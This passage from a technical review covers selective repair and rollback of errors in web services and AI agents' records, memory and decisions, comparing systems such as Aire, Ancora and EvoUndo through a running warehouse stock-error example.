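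Unless a service sets its own rule, a repair message must carry current credentials for the user who sent the original request. Chandra argues that this gives the user no new power, because that user could already undo the request by hand. This default rejects `create` messages because there is no earlier request to compare them with.

Customers usually can't cancel an order after it has shipped, but Aire's default would let them retroactively delete it with a valid login, so a supplier would need a stricter rule. *EvoChain* (Faria, Matos and colleagues, 2024) shows one way to limit this in shared supply-chain ledgers. Its rules state who may cancel a transaction and until when. For example, a shipping centre might be able to cancel the receipt of a package for one hour, or until someone confirms the whole shipment.

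EvoChain is less selective than Aire about which later work a cancellation affects. It treats a transaction as dependent on an earlier one if both changed the same object, and cancelling the earlier transaction affects both. Cancelling the stock agent's edit could therefore undo the move to Bay 7, as could happen in a provenance graph whose nodes are whole records.

Permission can also expire before anyone finds the error, because many access tokens last for minutes or hours and a stock error may last for months. Aire holds a rejected message until the user logs in again and supplies a new token. If the purchasing manager has left the company and the agent no longer exists, the two companies would have to agree on who may act instead.

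#### While the repair is incomplete

If the supplier is offline, the buyer's repaired records show no order while the supplier's records still show 360 units due for delivery. Chandra argues that web services can usually tolerate such differences, because other users may change their data at any time. In his example, an attacker changes a value stored in Amazon S3 from v0 to v1. A client reads v1, the service repairs itself, and the client then reads v0. To the client, this looks the same as another user writing v0 between the two reads, which it should already be able to handle.

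The argument fails if no ordinary request could have produced the temporary state. Chandra gives the example of a service that grants programs exclusive use of a file. During a repair, two programs could both act as if they had it. Services that guarantee a permanent version history have a similar problem, because removing a false version would break the guarantee. Chandra's solution keeps the original history, builds the repaired one as a separate branch, and marks that branch as current.

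Chandra examined the public interfaces of ten popular services, including Dropbox, Facebook and Salesforce, and concluded that most would work with partial repair either as they were or with branches added. He couldn't run Aire on them because their code was private.

In the stock example, the buyer's records would look as if someone had cancelled the order. That is harmless if the supplier accepts cancellations. If the supplier doesn't, the buyer's staff could see no delivery listed and fill Bay 7 shortly before a truck arrived.

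#### The four attack tests

Chandra knew of no real attack that had spread between web services in this way, so the researchers designed four:

- **A false login:** An administrator left a test setting on in a login service. An attacker used it to join a question-and-answer forum under someone else's name and posted a question with some code, which the forum copied to a code-sharing site.
- **A wrong permission:** An administrator added the attacker to a master list of permissions. A script copied the list to two spreadsheet services, where the attacker corrupted data.
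- **An unprotected list:** An administrator accidentally let anyone edit the master list, and the attacker joined it without help.
- **A copied error:** The attacker corrupted data in one spreadsheet, and a script copied the false values into another.

The fourth test is the closest to the stock error, because in it ordinary software passes on a wrong value. Aire removed the attacker's changes and kept the legitimate ones in all four tests. In the first test, it also sent the forum's administrator a corrected version of a daily email that had included the attacker's question, and notified a user who had downloaded the code.

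In the first repair, with 100 legitimate users on the forum, Aire re-executed 105 of the forum's 2,196 requests, mostly page views that had included the attacker's question. This took 84 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for the original workload. When the code-sharing site was offline, Aire still repaired the login service and the forum, then repaired the site once it was back online.

Chandra and colleagues report that Aire adds 19% to 30% processor overhead during normal operation and stores 6 to 9 KB per request. The forum handled about 18 page views a second instead of 22, and about 16 new questions a second instead of 23. This overhead is moderate, but repair stops at the first service that doesn't run Aire, so the buyer would gain little from installing it unless the supplier and the carrier did too.

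### Ancora's test on current web software

*ANCORA* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the newest of these systems, works with several programming languages and databases. Its main contribution is to identify which database changes a particular web request made.

Matching database changes to the request that made them is difficult because many requests to a web application share a few database connections, and the database's log may not show which request made each change. Only one request can use a connection at a time, so Ancora records which connection the bad request used and exactly when, then finds the changes that arrived over that connection in that period. For files, it traces every program that the request started. An operator might be able to use the same method to tell apart the changes made by two agents that share a database login.

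Once Ancora has identified the bad changes, it restores a snapshot and reapplies all the recorded changes except those. Peng and colleagues tested it on ten applications with 20 known vulnerabilities and up to 150 simultaneous connections. They report that Ancora exactly restored the changes for 99.9% of requests. The few errors occurred when the logging tool dropped events under heavy load. An earlier system, Sanare, uses machine learning to match changes to requests. With 150 connections, it exactly restored database changes for only 24% of requests and file changes for 26%.

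At worst, Ancora increased response times by 19.8% and reduced throughput by 17.8%. It stored an average of 580 KiB per request, roughly 60 to 100 times as much as Aire did on the forum, although the applications differ. Recovery from 1,000 malicious database operations took nine seconds on average and 46 seconds at most.

Ancora reapplies legitimate changes but doesn't rerun the application code that decided on them. In the stock error, it would remove the stock agent's 40 and keep Bay 7, but it would also restore the purchasing agent's order in the buyer's database, because that request wasn't malicious. Its high accuracy therefore doesn't show that it can correct decisions based on false data. Ancora can identify requests to outside services, but a person has to reverse them.

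### A direct test on agents' own settings

All of these results come from conventional software. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested selective repair on the software around an agent, including its prompts, tools and files. In each of 300 tasks, the goal was to undo one change to this setup and keep a later, legitimate one.

| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
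|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run undo steps written by a language model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the snapshot always erased the later change, as in Waghmare and Sufi's test on text files. Saving only the old values worked perfectly when the two changes were in different parts of the setup, and it used less than a sixth of the storage.

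The right-hand column is closer to the stock error, where both edits are in one record. In one of its cases, an item was added to an ordered list that the first change had already altered. If the software had saved the list as a single value, restoring the earlier value would also remove the new item. A database that stores the quantity and the location as separate fields should avoid this problem.

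The language model's undo steps never succeeded where the saved values failed. In a separate set of 600 tasks, the model produced 478 changes that did what the task required, but its undo steps failed the tests for 197 of them. A fixed program with a wider choice of undo operations could reverse 191 of those 197. An operator would therefore do better to have ordinary software save the old values than to ask the agent how to reverse its own work.

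Sah and colleagues tested repairing settings, and no agent had to reconsider a decision it had based on the undone change. The experiment supports the first half of the algorithm, which removes the bad edit, but provides no evidence about the second half.

### Re-executing an agent's decisions

Ordinary programs usually do the same thing when they receive the same input, but there was already an exception in Retro. When the command that created Alice's account ran again without Eve's account in the file, it would have given Alice a different user number, forcing Retro to re-execute everything Alice had done. Kim solved this by trying Alice's original number first and letting the command choose a new one only if that failed.

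Agents are likely to cause this problem much more often. Suppose the purchasing agent had also bought packing tape in the same run, choosing among three equally good sellers. When the agent runs again with the correct stock figure, it correctly places no order for 360 units, but it may choose a different tape seller. The repair software would then needlessly cancel the original tape order and place another.

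Recorded model responses wouldn't prevent this, because changing 40 to 400 near the start of a run changes every later prompt, and the recorded responses no longer match. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding and repairing agents' mistakes, re-executes every step after the one it changes.

Comparing actions instead of wording could reduce the damage. When Retro reran a program that an attacker had altered, it matched the new system calls to the old ones, kept the results of identical calls and cancelled the old calls that no longer occurred. The software could match an agent's tool calls in the same way. It could also keep an original decision that was still acceptable, as Retro kept Alice's user number, so the tape order would remain in place even if the agent now preferred another seller. Someone would have to define "acceptable" for each type of decision, because I/O logs alone can't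 supply that definition.

Aire could make the variation worse because it may re-execute the same request several times as corrected answers arrive from other companies. If an agent chose differently each time, every rerun could send the supplier another correction, and the supplier's own agent might then respond differently.

Several newer systems repair only part of an agent's run. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists MAGE, ALAS, ReflexGrad and CausalFlow. *DART* (2026) also checks whether an earlier point is still a valid place to restart, given the later work that depends on it and any effects outside the system. But *AgentRewind* (2026) argues that DART needs a workflow with explicit steps, which limits its use for agents that choose their own steps.

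For the stock error, it is probably safest to have software correct the record and list the decisions that used the false quantity, then have a person choose which of those decisions to change. *Always-On Agents* notes that most systems can't produce such a list after an agent acts on a bad record.

### What agents and people remember

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that restoring a database row leaves the false premise in the context of a model that has already read it. The purchasing agent might still have "Stock is down to 40" in its notes, and could act on that the next day without checking the record. Wang and colleagues recommend that when a system invalidates a memory, it should also find the claims and actions that relied on it.

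Erasing all the agent's notes from that day would also remove useful information. AgentRewind restores an agent's context and environment together but keeps written lessons from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) objects that some of these lessons may no longer be true after the restoration. The paper's own method separates facts about the abandoned attempt, such as "an order is on its way," from reusable lessons, such as "ask about large drops in stock," so that only the lessons are kept.

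Rollback can't change what people remember. If a salesperson saw the incorrect stock count of 40 and told a customer that the product was nearly sold out, the company can only send a correction. Retro sends simple corrections by emailing users the difference between what a command originally showed them and what it would have shown without the attack. Chandra acknowledges that repair can't recover private data once someone has read it, although the log can help identify who read it.

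People's decisions can also depend on an error. Suppose the employee chose Bay 7 because it was a small bay and the record listed only 40 units. The repair software can't rerun the employee's decision with the correct number, and changing the location back to Bay 2 would be wrong because the goods are in Bay 7. The software can keep the location and notify the employee that the quantity has changed, and the employee can then decide whether to move all 400 units again.
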